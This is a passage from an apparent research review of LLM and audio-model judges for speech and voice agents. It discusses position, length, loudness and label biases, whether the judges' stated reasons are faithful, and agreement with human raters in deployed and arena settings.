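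Park and colleagues modelled their descriptions on TRACE but did not test TRACE. Their judges had to name the emotion, which was already given in the label. TRACE's judge has to choose between two responses, so it must still work out which emotion the request called for. The audit therefore doesn't show that TRACE's verdicts are usually wrong.

Without an emotion label, the acoustic measurements raised accuracy only slightly above the 12.5% expected from guessing. This suggests that TRACE's judge would rarely catch a mistake by its emotion classifier, because the measurements give a text model little to check the label against. This fits TRACE's much lower score on S2S-Arena without the classifier, though its SpeakBench score barely changed. A developer could measure TRACE's dependence on the classifier directly by swapping the emotion scores of two responses and counting how often the delivery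 verdict changes.

### Why wrong language labels did less harm

Park and colleagues repeated the test with language instead of emotion, using clips in English, French, German and Japanese. When given the recording and a wrong label, four of the six judges still named the right language at least 97% of the time. The researchers conclude that a judge ignores a wrong label when it can recognise the answer from the audio.

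However, each written description included a transcript, so a judge could tell that a French transcript was wrongly labelled "Japanese" without hearing the recording. Gemini 3 Flash rejected every wrong label even without the recording. Voxtral identified only 3% of the languages from recordings alone, but it was right 85% of the time when given a transcript, a wrong label and no recording.

Another part of the audit provides a cleaner test, because the prompt contained a wrong label and the judge had the recording but no written description. Gemini 3 Flash never repeated the wrong language, which is good evidence that it used the sound. It repeated the wrong emotion 58% to 85% of the time, depending on where the label appeared in the prompt. A simple explanation for both tests is that judges reject a label when what they hear or read clearly contradicts it. Language is obvious in either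 form, but these judges often couldn't identify the emotion on their own.

The position of a false label can matter as much as its content. GPT-Audio repeated the wrong emotion 45% of the time when the label came after the question and 99% when it appeared as a hint in the scoring rubric, so putting a suggested answer in a rubric is risky. Voxtral seldom repeated wrong emotion labels, but it was right only 32% of the time even when the label was correct, so this doesn't show that it listened carefully.

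### The order of the clips

Position bias is common in text judges and can be extreme in audio judges. Park and colleagues joined each pair of clips into one file, separated by a tone, and played the judge both orders. Each cell gives the share of pairs on which the judge chose the same position both times, then its accuracy.

| Judge | Clean or noisy | Angry or neutral | More natural | Same speaker as a reference clip |
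|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5% / 98% | 17% / 92% | 42% / 69% | 17% / 88% |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 38% / 26% | 27% / 87% | 55% / 58% | 49% / 64% |
| Voxtral Small | 60% / 60% | 47% / 60% | 87% / 48% | 80% / 51% |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 97% / 51% | 36% / 54% | 76% / 52% | 82% / 51% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 100% / 50% | 10% / 95% | 87% / 53% | 100% / 50% |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% | 100% / 50% |

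Qwen3-Omni Thinking chose the same position on every pair, so its verdicts reveal nothing about the clips. Audio Flamingo 3 also always chose the same position when comparing clean and noisy speech, but it was excellent at picking the angry clip. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence that a judge can compare clips on another task.

A judge that picks the same position in both orders is right once and wrong once. If this happens on a share *L* of pairs, and the judge is right with probability *q* on the rest, then

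accuracy = *L*/2 + (1 − *L*) × *q*

For Gemini 3 Flash on naturalness, *L* is 0.42 and accuracy is 0.69, so *q* is about 0.83. A developer who runs the judge on both orders and keeps only the consistent verdicts would have verdicts on 58% of the pairs, and about five in six of those would be correct. The pairs differed clearly, with listeners' average ratings at least one point apart on a five-point scale.

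Joining the clips has mixed effects. GPT-Audio chose the same position on 97% of the clean-or-noisy pairs when the clips were joined and on 61% when they were separate. But its accuracy fell to 39% with separate clips, because its consistent verdicts usually favored the noisy clip. On the speaker task, Gemini 3 Flash was 88% accurate with joined clips and 50% accurate with separate ones, because it chose the same position every time when the clips were separate.

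Manakul and colleagues found less position bias when judges compared the content of spoken answers. GPT-4o-Audio gave stable verdicts on 90% of pairs, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 87%, and the older Gemini 1.5 Flash on 77%. GPT-4o-Audio was much worse on speaking rate, where it named the second clip as faster in both orders on 49% of pairs. On the naturalness of synthetic speech, it showed more position bias when the clips were closer in quality.

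Audio models also show position bias outside judging. *Hearing the Order* (2025) found it in all six models it tested on multiple-choice questions. Averaging over different orders of the options reduced the bias but required more computation.

### Noise and length

Manakul and colleagues also added white noise to spoken Chatbot Arena answers until it was almost as strong as the speech. GPT-4o-Audio kept most of its verdicts, ranging from 73% of ties to 93% of verdicts in the most stable category. This shows that it could still make out most of the words, but the prompt told it to consider only the content, so the test doesn't show whether it could assess delivery through noise. Keeping the same verdicts also doesn't make them accurate, since a judge that always picked the first answer would keep all of its verdicts.

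Manakul and colleagues tested for length bias using pairs that human voters had called a tie, where one answer was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer. Every judge tended to choose the longer answer. Some of this preference may be reasonable, because each tie came from a single voter and the longer answer may sometimes have been slightly better. They argue that the bias hardly affected their rankings, because it mattered mainly for close pairs and didn't favor any particular system.

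### Louder, richer and happier speech

In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) varied qualities that listeners might also care about. They made clips louder, replaced simplified sentences with fuller ones that had the same meaning, and compared emotional recordings with neutral recordings of the same sentence by the same speaker. One simplified sentence was "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide"; in the original, the name "has hence been used for a number of other" settlements.

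Five judges compared the clips: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three models trained to assess speech (SpeechJudge, UniSRM and SQ-LLM). Fifteen listeners compared a sample of 60 pairs. The table shows how often each group preferred the changed clip, counting a tie as half a preference.

| Change | Listeners | Average of the judges | Range across judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 decibels louder | 61% | 58% | 54% to 62% |
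| Richer wording | 55% | 71% | 57% to 85% |
| Sad instead of neutral | 22% | 40% | 33% to 56% |
| Happy instead of neutral | 41% | 53% | 47% to 60% |

The clearest difference is in richer wording. The judges chose the richer version 70% of the time even when the shorter one was padded with silence to the same duration. Length alone does not explain this preference, because adding silence or repeating the shorter sentence made the judges slightly less likely to choose a clip. Telling Gemini 3.1 Pro to ignore length had almost no effect.

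The judges' results vary widely around the average. The listeners' result for richer wording came from only 18 pairs and has a 95% interval of 46% to 63%. SpeechJudge, at 57%, is well within that interval, while UniSRM, at 85%, is far above it. For happy speech, SpeechJudge and Gemini 2.5 Pro are also within the listeners' interval. The audit shows that some judges overvalue these features, but not that all do.

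### When a preference people share is still a mistake

Listeners preferred the louder clips at least as strongly as the judges did. Whether the judges' preference counts as an error depends on what the judges are used for.

Listeners tend to choose the louder of two clips, so a judge that favours louder clips can predict their choices well. But if a developer wants to know which system produces better speech, both the judge's and the listeners' verdicts are misleading, because anyone can turn up the volume without improving the system. Measuring agreement with listeners can't reveal this problem, since sharing their preference raises the judge's score.

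If two speech systems are equally good but one produces files that are 6 decibels louder, listeners and judges would both tend to rank the louder one higher, and a system trained on the judge's scores could learn to produce louder speech. To prevent this, Huo and colleagues recommend setting all clips to the same loudness before anyone judges them. They also suggest trimming silence from the ends. When UniSRM compared two clips, it almost always rejected the one with a second of silence added at each end, although it gave them nearly the same score when it rated them separately.

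The loudness result may partly reflect how quiet the original clips were. They were 7 decibels below the level the researchers used for the emotional recordings, so the louder versions may have been easier to hear. Being easy to hear is an advantage for a voice assistant in a noisy kitchen, so a developer might want the judge to reward it.

Listeners disliked sad speech even more than most of the judges did, but the question was about naturalness and overall quality and didn't mention what the speaker was trying to convey. A sad voice may be right for a funeral scene in an audiobook, and a judge that copied the listeners' general preference would then choose the wrong reading. Telling both the judge and the listeners the intended emotion would make their verdicts more useful.

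### What the judges' reasons leave out

Huo and colleagues searched the judges' written reasons for words that named the change, such as "loud" or "volume". In the loudness test, none of UniSRM's reasons contained either word, and fewer than 1% mentioned level, amplitude or decibels. All of its reasons mentioned prosody, naturalness or quality.

These low rates need to be compared with how often each change decided the verdict. UniSRM preferred the louder clip 57.5% of the time. If the verdicts that loudness didn't affect were evenly split, loudness decided about 15% of all verdicts, so it should have come up in about 15% of the reasons if they were complete. For richer wording, the same calculation gives 69%, yet length came up in no more than 3% of the reasons. That gap is far too large to be explained by the changes rarely affecting verdicts.

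Judges did better with repeated speech, which four of them mentioned in 6% to 28% of cases. But Gemini 2.5 Pro marked down the repeated clip about equally often whether or not it mentioned the repetition.

A judge can also describe a recording accurately but draw the wrong conclusion. SpeechJudge compared two readings of "One two three, where is your breakfast" and gave the neutral one 9 out of 10 and the sad one 2. It described the sad reading's flat intonation, slow pace and long pauses, but treated them as signs of an artificial voice even though the speaker was human.

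Researchers call reasons "faithful" if they reflect what produced the verdict. Huo and colleagues cite experiments in which editing an audio model's written reasoning often changed its answer. This is evidence that the answer depends on the reasoning, but the reasoning can still misdescribe the recording. A word search of UniSRM's reasons can't establish whether they are faithful either, because "prosody" could be a vague reference to several of the changes. It does show that someone reading those reasons couldn't tell that volume had affected the verdict.

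### Whether newer models do better

The newest judge in these four studies is Gemini 3.1 Pro, from February 2026. None of the studies tested Gemini 3.8 Flash, which judged the performances in DRAMA-Eval. The oldest tests, by Manakul and colleagues, used a December 2024 version of GPT-4o-Audio and an April 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The audits give little sign that these problems disappear in newer models. Accuracy on Miller and colleagues' native single-turn task rose from 60% with Gemini 2.5 Pro to 65% with Gemini 3 Pro, but accuracy on the longer conversations fell from 55% to 52%. The Flash models didn't improve on either task. Gemini 3.1 Pro preferred louder and richer speech slightly more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. It also had a large position bias on the emotional recordings, where swapping the order of the clips changed its preference rate by an average of 68 percentage points.

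A test of newer voice assistants could be adapted for judges. *Almost Human, Except When It Matters* (2026) gives each of 28 systems a recording and, separately, the exact transcript. It then makes the same comparison for a pipeline whose language model sees only a speech recogniser's output:

benefit of hearing = (system's score with audio − with transcript) − (pipeline's score with audio − with transcript)

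The second bracket removes the effect of recognition errors, so a positive result suggests the system used more than the words. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live passed only after the researchers excluded seven cases where the cue was a masked word, which can show up in a transcript. Applied to a judge, the test would score its agreement with listeners and would need pairs where the voice changes the right answer.

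## Evidence from live conversations and deployed voice agents

Researchers usually test LLM judges on responses that differ in a known way. Deployed products rarely provide such responses, because most of their conversations are competent and similar. High agreement on these conversations may mean only that the judge and the human raters both rate nearly all of them as acceptable.

### Customer-support calls at Salesforce

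The most detailed study of a deployed voice agent is *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026), in which Salesforce tested two audio judges it uses on a customer-support agent. Of the 209 recordings, 152 were ordinary conversations with simulated callers, who had various accents and sometimes whispered or interrupted. The other 57 were good recordings that the researchers had deliberately damaged. Three contracted raters scored every recording from 1 to 5 on eight dimensions, after a practice round and a meeting about how to read the scale. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the same recordings from the raw audio.

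The paper concludes that the judge can serve as a substitute or "fourth rater" on some dimensions. For six dimensions, the judge came within one point of the raters' average on 60% to 92% of recordings. On five, its rank correlation with a rater was within 0.07 of the raters' correlation with each other. The last column of the table is calculated from the paper's counts of recordings that averaged 4 or more.

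| Dimension | Correlation, two raters | Correlation, judge and a rater | Judge within one point of the average | Always answering 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accent handling | 0.08 | 0.04 | 92% | 97% |
| Speech clarity | 0.01 | 0.08 | 91% | 89% |
| Audio clarity | 0.47 | 0.25 | 89% | 87% |
| Natural prosody | 0.11 | 0.08 | 67% | 60% |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 0.09 | 0.13 | 67% | 91% |
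| Audio quality in interruptions | 0.25 | 0.11 | 60% | 27% |
| Matching the caller's pace | 0.17 | 0.10 | 49% | 67% |
| Overall fidelity | 0.11 | −0.01 | 44% | 84% |

A judge that gave every recording a 5 would have scored higher than Gemini on four of the eight dimensions. Always answering 4 would do at least as well as always answering 5, because any average between 4 and 5 is within a point of both. Gemini's figure for overall fidelity is low partly because its scale for that dimension had only three levels.

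The correlations are just as easy to match, because random scores have an expected correlation of zero, which is within 0.11 of the raters' figure on five dimensions. The researchers acknowledge that they chose their 0.07 cut-off after seeing the data. If two raters correlate at only 0.1, a perfect judge would correlate with either of them at about 0.32. A study would then need to average about 27 raters to reach a reliability of 0.75, so adding a fourth rater like the first three would help very little.

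Krippendorff's alpha among the raters was between −0.15 and 0.08. All three raters were within a point of each other on only 51% of recordings for speech clarity and 18% for interruptions. On speech clarity, one rater averaged 3.7 and another 4.9, so part of the low alpha reflects real disagreement about how strict to be. Sayyad and colleagues attribute the low alpha to scores clustering at the top of the scale, which does push alpha towards zero. They also write that the raters agreed on the vast majority of recordings, but the 91% they cite for speech clarity is the judge's agreement with the raters' average.

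The only substantial correlation between raters, 0.47 for audio clarity, came from the damaged recordings. On the 152 ordinary conversations, it fell to 0.07, and the judge's correlation with a rater fell to 0.04. The raters could hear damage but did not agree on which ordinary calls were clearer, so the study is poor evidence that the judge can replace a rater on ordinary calls. It also doesn't show that the judge is bad at the task.

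### Damage under different headings

The researchers damaged the recordings in six ways, such as adding noise, inserting a silence or clipping the sound (flattening its loudest peaks). For each kind of damage and each dimension, they counted how many recordings scored at least a point lower than the undamaged version. Each combination had at most eight recordings, and the paper reports that the judge was at least as sensitive as people in 45 of the 48 combinations.

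That number is less impressive because people rarely reacted either. In 37 of the 48 combinations, the raters' average score fell by a point on at most one clip. Under the paper's test, a judge that never lowered a score would have counted as no less sensitive than people in 40 combinations. Only two differences remain under a stricter test that accounts for the judge and the raters having scored the same clips. In both, people marked down all eight clips and the judge marked down none.

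The more useful finding is that the judge and the raters penalised the same damage under different headings.

| Damage | Dimension | Clips raters marked down | Clips the judge marked down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipping | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Clipping | Natural prosody | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Clipping | Overall fidelity | 0 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Noise | Audio clarity | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Noise | Pronunciation | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
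| Noise | Accent handling | 0 of 8 | 5 of 8 |

A developer who watched only the audio-clarity score would miss clipping. Sayyad and colleagues sensibly suggest a small program that detects clipping directly and sends those calls to a person. It isn't clear that the raters are right about noise. The agent pronounced the names exactly as before, but the scale also covers whether the names were clear. Some of the judge's fours and fives may be due to chance, and the paper doesn't report how often the judge's score drops when the judge rates an undamaged recording a second time.

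### Judging whether a conversation went well

Participants can report things about a conversation that an outside rater has to guess. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues, 2026) used CANDOR, a collection of recorded conversations between strangers who had to talk for at least 25 minutes and then answered a survey. The study converted the survey answers into a success score from 0 to 1 for each of 1,636 conversations. Four open-weight models then scored the recordings or their transcripts.

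The highest correlation with the participants' reports was 0.32, from Phi-4-Multimodal using audio. Qwen3.5-27B reached 0.28 using transcripts, and neither audio nor transcripts worked better for every model. These figures are slightly inflated because the researchers tried several prompts and reported the best result for each model. The researchers also don't report how closely the two people in a conversation agreed about it, which would help show how well any judge could predict their reports.

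Phi-4 distinguished highly successful conversations from unsuccessful ones 94% of the time, but picking the longer transcript was right 83% of the time. On more typical pairs, the best judge was right 66% of the time, and picking the longer transcript was right 61% of the time. Comparing two conversations directly did not help, and two of the models picked whichever came first about 90% of the time.

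The same team also released 200 calls in which a person booked or changed a flight with one of four AI agents or a human agent. Outside raters labeled them by comparing calls about the same booking. A held-back rater agreed with the others 84% of the time on which agent handled the task better and 87% of the time on which sounded more human. The best LLM judges agreed with the raters 65% and 67% of the time, while always picking the shorter call gave 65% and 60% agreement.

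Qwen3-Omni, judging from audio, was right only 38% of the time on both questions, significantly worse than guessing. A preference for longer calls would explain this, since always choosing the longer one would score 35% and 40%. Longer conversations tend to be better when strangers are chatting but worse when someone is trying to change a flight, so a judge that looks accurate on one kind of conversation can do worse than guessing on another. All of these judges were fairly small models, and a leading commercial model might do much better.

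### After a change of judge model

Sayyad and colleagues also rescored their recordings with two newer Gemini models, using the same prompts. On audio clarity, Gemini 3.1 Pro's correlation with a rater was 0.20, close to the older model's 0.25, but its average score was 2.8, compared with the raters' 4.3. Its scores were within a point of the raters' average 35% of the time, compared with 89% for the older model. The researchers suggest having people check calls that score below 4 on audio clarity. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, people would probably have to check most calls under that rule.

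Gemini 3.5 Flash's results support the fourth-rater claim better than the paper's main result does. Its scores correlated with raters' scores more strongly than the raters' scores correlated with each other on seven of the eight dimensions, including interruptions (0.40 against 0.25). The paper counts it as matching people on only four because any gap above 0.07 is treated as a miss, even when the judge's agreement was the higher of the two. These correlations include the damaged recordings, so they may be lower on ordinary calls.

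A shift in scores is easy to correct. Züfle and colleagues propose a fixed "anchor" set of 32 CANDOR conversations for which people's scores are known. A developer runs the new judge on the set and rescales its scores to have the same average and spread as the human ones:

calibrated score = human mean + (judge's score − judge's mean) × (human SD / judge's SD)

The human scores on the anchor set have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation (SD) of 0.094. Suppose a new judge's scores on the same set average 6 out of 10 with an SD of 1.5. A score of 7.5 is one SD above that judge's mean, so it becomes 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88. Although the researchers fitted the correction only on CANDOR, it reduced the average distance between different judges' score distributions on the flight calls by 64% to 80%.

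The correction never changes the order of the scores, so a judge that ranks conversations badly still does so afterwards. It can also make a weak judge look more informative than it is, because calibrated scores exaggerate how far a single conversation differs from the average. If the judge's correlation with people is 0.3, a conversation it scores one SD above average is likely to be only about 0.3 SD above average in people's reports, which is 0.81 instead of 0.88. Calibrated scores are still useful for comparing one judge's output with another's.

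The same approach would work for a support line, using a few of its own calls. If the gap between the judge's score and the raters' average has a standard deviation of one point, 32 calls are enough to estimate the average gap to within about 0.35 points. That is easily precise enough to detect a shift of 1.5 points.

### Meetings and other group conversations

In group conversations, a model must also work out who is talking to whom. *MultiTalk* (2026) tests speech models on recordings of real meetings, dinners and similar conversations, which last 33 minutes on average. The model takes the place of one named participant. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, then scores the transcript, with the model's words inserted, on qualities such as relevance, keeping track of speakers and handling disagreement.

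On 100 samples, 20 from each of five models, the judge's final scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 with human scores. A second judge, Qwen3.5-27B, reached 0.85. Both correlations are far higher than any in the Salesforce study, but the samples also varied far more. About two-fifths of the benchmark is in Chinese, and two of the five models scored below 0.4 out of 100 on that part. Much of the correlation may therefore come from separating models that could barely take part from those that partly could. The paper reports neither the number of raters nor how well they agreed, so the judges' correlations can't be compared with agreement between humans.

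The test also uses recordings of the other participants instead of a live conversation, so they can't react to what the model says. The judge's scores don't directly measure delays or badly timed interruptions.

*MP-Bench* (2026), which also tests voice agents in groups, does report human agreement. Three annotators and an LLM judge read the same 280 transcripts of group discussions and decided whether the agent had behaved appropriately. Agreement among the annotators was 0.745 (alpha), and agreement between the judge and their majority verdict was 0.646 (kappa). The paper calls the judge reliable, but it probably agreed with the annotators clearly less than another annotator would have, since a majority is normally easier to match than a single rater.

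### The person in the conversation and the outside rater

Participants know what they meant to say, how long a pause felt and whether the answer was useful to them. Outside raters can compare many conversations and check them against records, and several of them can rate the same conversation. An LLM judge that agrees with one group won't necessarily agree with the other.

*Evaluating Speech-to-Text × LLM × Text-to-Speech Combinations for AI Interview Systems* (Ansari, Yazdani and colleagues, 2025) compared candidates' ratings of an AI job interviewer with scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave based on the transcripts. The study sampled 6,500 interviews from a system that had conducted over 300,000. Claude scored the interviewer's conversation, its technical quality and the accuracy of its skill assessments. These scores correlated only weakly with the candidates' ratings, at 0.08, 0.07 and 0.01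 respectively.

Several things besides a bad judge could weaken the correlations. Both sets of scores were bunched near the top, with candidates giving about 4.4 stars on average. The researchers removed filler words and tidied the grammar before judging, which could hide an awkward exchange. Candidates also can't know whether the system assessed their skills accurately. In the judge's prompt, the researchers named the language model that conducted the interview and told the judge to take it into account, which could bias comparisons between versions of the system.

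Ratings from participants are noisy too. In *Putting HUMANS first* (Gan, Held and Yang, 2026), 776 people each talked to one of seven voice assistant models for ten minutes, then rated the conversation on a six-point scale. Based on a calculation from the published averages and standard errors, the choice of model explains only about 14% of the variation in overall satisfaction. The rest comes from the people, the tasks and how each conversation went. As on Chatbot Arena, no conversation had a second rating to compare with the first.

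People who guess which dialogue a user would prefer often disagree with each other. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), two annotators read each pair of dialogues and chose the one they thought the user would find more satisfying. They agreed with each other 47% of the time and with two LLM judges 59% of the time. Ties explain part of the gap, because annotators called a tie in 22% of their ratings and the judges rarely did. If the annotators called ties independently, they agreed about 70% of the time when both picked a winner. The judge Gemma 4 agreed about 76% of the time with an annotator who picked a winner. With 175 pairs of dialogues, that difference could easily be due to chance.

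Satisfaction can also be unrelated to whether the agent did its job. In *GAUGE* (2026), a panel rated 150 conversations with task-handling agents. The agent had failed at the task in 57.5% of the conversations the panel found satisfying, compared with 57.3% of the whole sample. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which checked the conversations against the agent's policy, tracked success much better than the panel's satisfaction ratings did. A judge that matched those ratings perfectly would not have helped find failures.

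The right human standard therefore depends on the question, and a judge may meet it for only some qualities. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with human raters on telecom and retail calls and found that the judges' reliability varied with the quality being scored and how the judge was set up.

### Live voice arenas

Voice arenas let people talk to anonymous models and vote on their answers, as Chatbot Arena does for text. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) reports 7,500 votes from Talk Arena, where 484 paid participants put spoken questions to six systems that answered in text. A pipeline combining a speech recogniser with the small text model Llama 3 8B ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o. Most requests depended only on the words, and users who explained their votes most often mentioned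 how detailed an answer was.

None of 20 automatic benchmarks closely matched the voters' ranking of the six systems. The highest Kendall's tau was 0.33, meaning that the benchmark and the voters put 10 of the 15 pairs of systems in the same order. A random ranking would score higher about one time in seven. Many of these benchmarks tested narrow skills such as recognising emotion or guessing a speaker's age, so the mismatch is stronger evidence about the choice of tasks than about LLM judges.

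Gan and colleagues combined 40 tasks into a broader set of tests, and the models' average scores correlated more strongly with users' satisfaction, at 0.85. With only seven models, the 95% interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.98. The researchers then trained a regression to predict satisfaction from 100 selected test items and report a correlation of 0.98. In each round, the regression had trained on six of the seven models in that correlation, so the figure mostly shows how well the regression fits models it has already seen. The researchers acknowledge that this inflates the figure.

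Users' complaints suggest that the tests missed problems with speaking style and answer length. Among dissatisfied users, 43% mentioned a robotic way of speaking and 17% mentioned long-winded answers, while only 9% mentioned poor speech recognition. However, overall satisfaction was more closely related to ratings of whether the assistant completed the task than to ratings of naturalness, so users may tolerate a voice they dislike if the assistant is useful.

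Scale AI's Voice Showdown collects votes during people's own conversations. Gosai, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Voice Showdown* how the app occasionally offers users two answers to something they have just said. It gives the user's current model a new voice so that the user can't recognise it, and matches the two voices by gender. According to VentureBeat's *Scale AI launches Voice Showdown*, the app then switches users to the model they chose, which gives them a reason to vote carefully.

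OpenAI's GPT Realtime 1.5 did well on an automatic test of long conversations but came last of six in the speech-to-speech ranking in March 2026. Users blamed about half of its losses on mishearing, and it replied in English to about 20% of prompts in other languages. One user mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" and got information about risk management. An outside judge that misheard the name the same way could have rated the answer as relevant, but the user knew it was wrong.

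User votes are also biased, as in Voice Showdown, where users preferred longer answers. Adjusting for length and formatting reduced Grok Voice's gap to the leader from 36 points to 9. Neither this adjustment nor AlpacaEval's length correction separates useful detail from filler.

The Speech Agent Arena, which Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in August, compares models on whole calls. A participant attempts the same task, such as booking a dental appointment, with two anonymous models and then picks a favourite. Artificial Analysis separately uses an LLM judge to assess whether the model took the right final action with the right details, excluding calls where the participant strayed from the task. These are the top four entries on its *Speech Agent Arena LeaderBoard*.

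| Model | Preference rating (Elo) | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, minimal reasoning | 1046 | 74.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, high reasoning | 1014 | 71.8% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1000 | 85.1% |
| GPT Realtime (August 2025) | 944 | 89.4% |

The two rankings are nearly opposite for these four models. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer the first model to the fourth in about 64% of votes, although the first model completed 15 percentage points fewer tasks. Both rankings could be right, because a caller may enjoy a quick, pleasant conversation and hear that the appointment is booked, but be unable to check whether the agent entered the right date.
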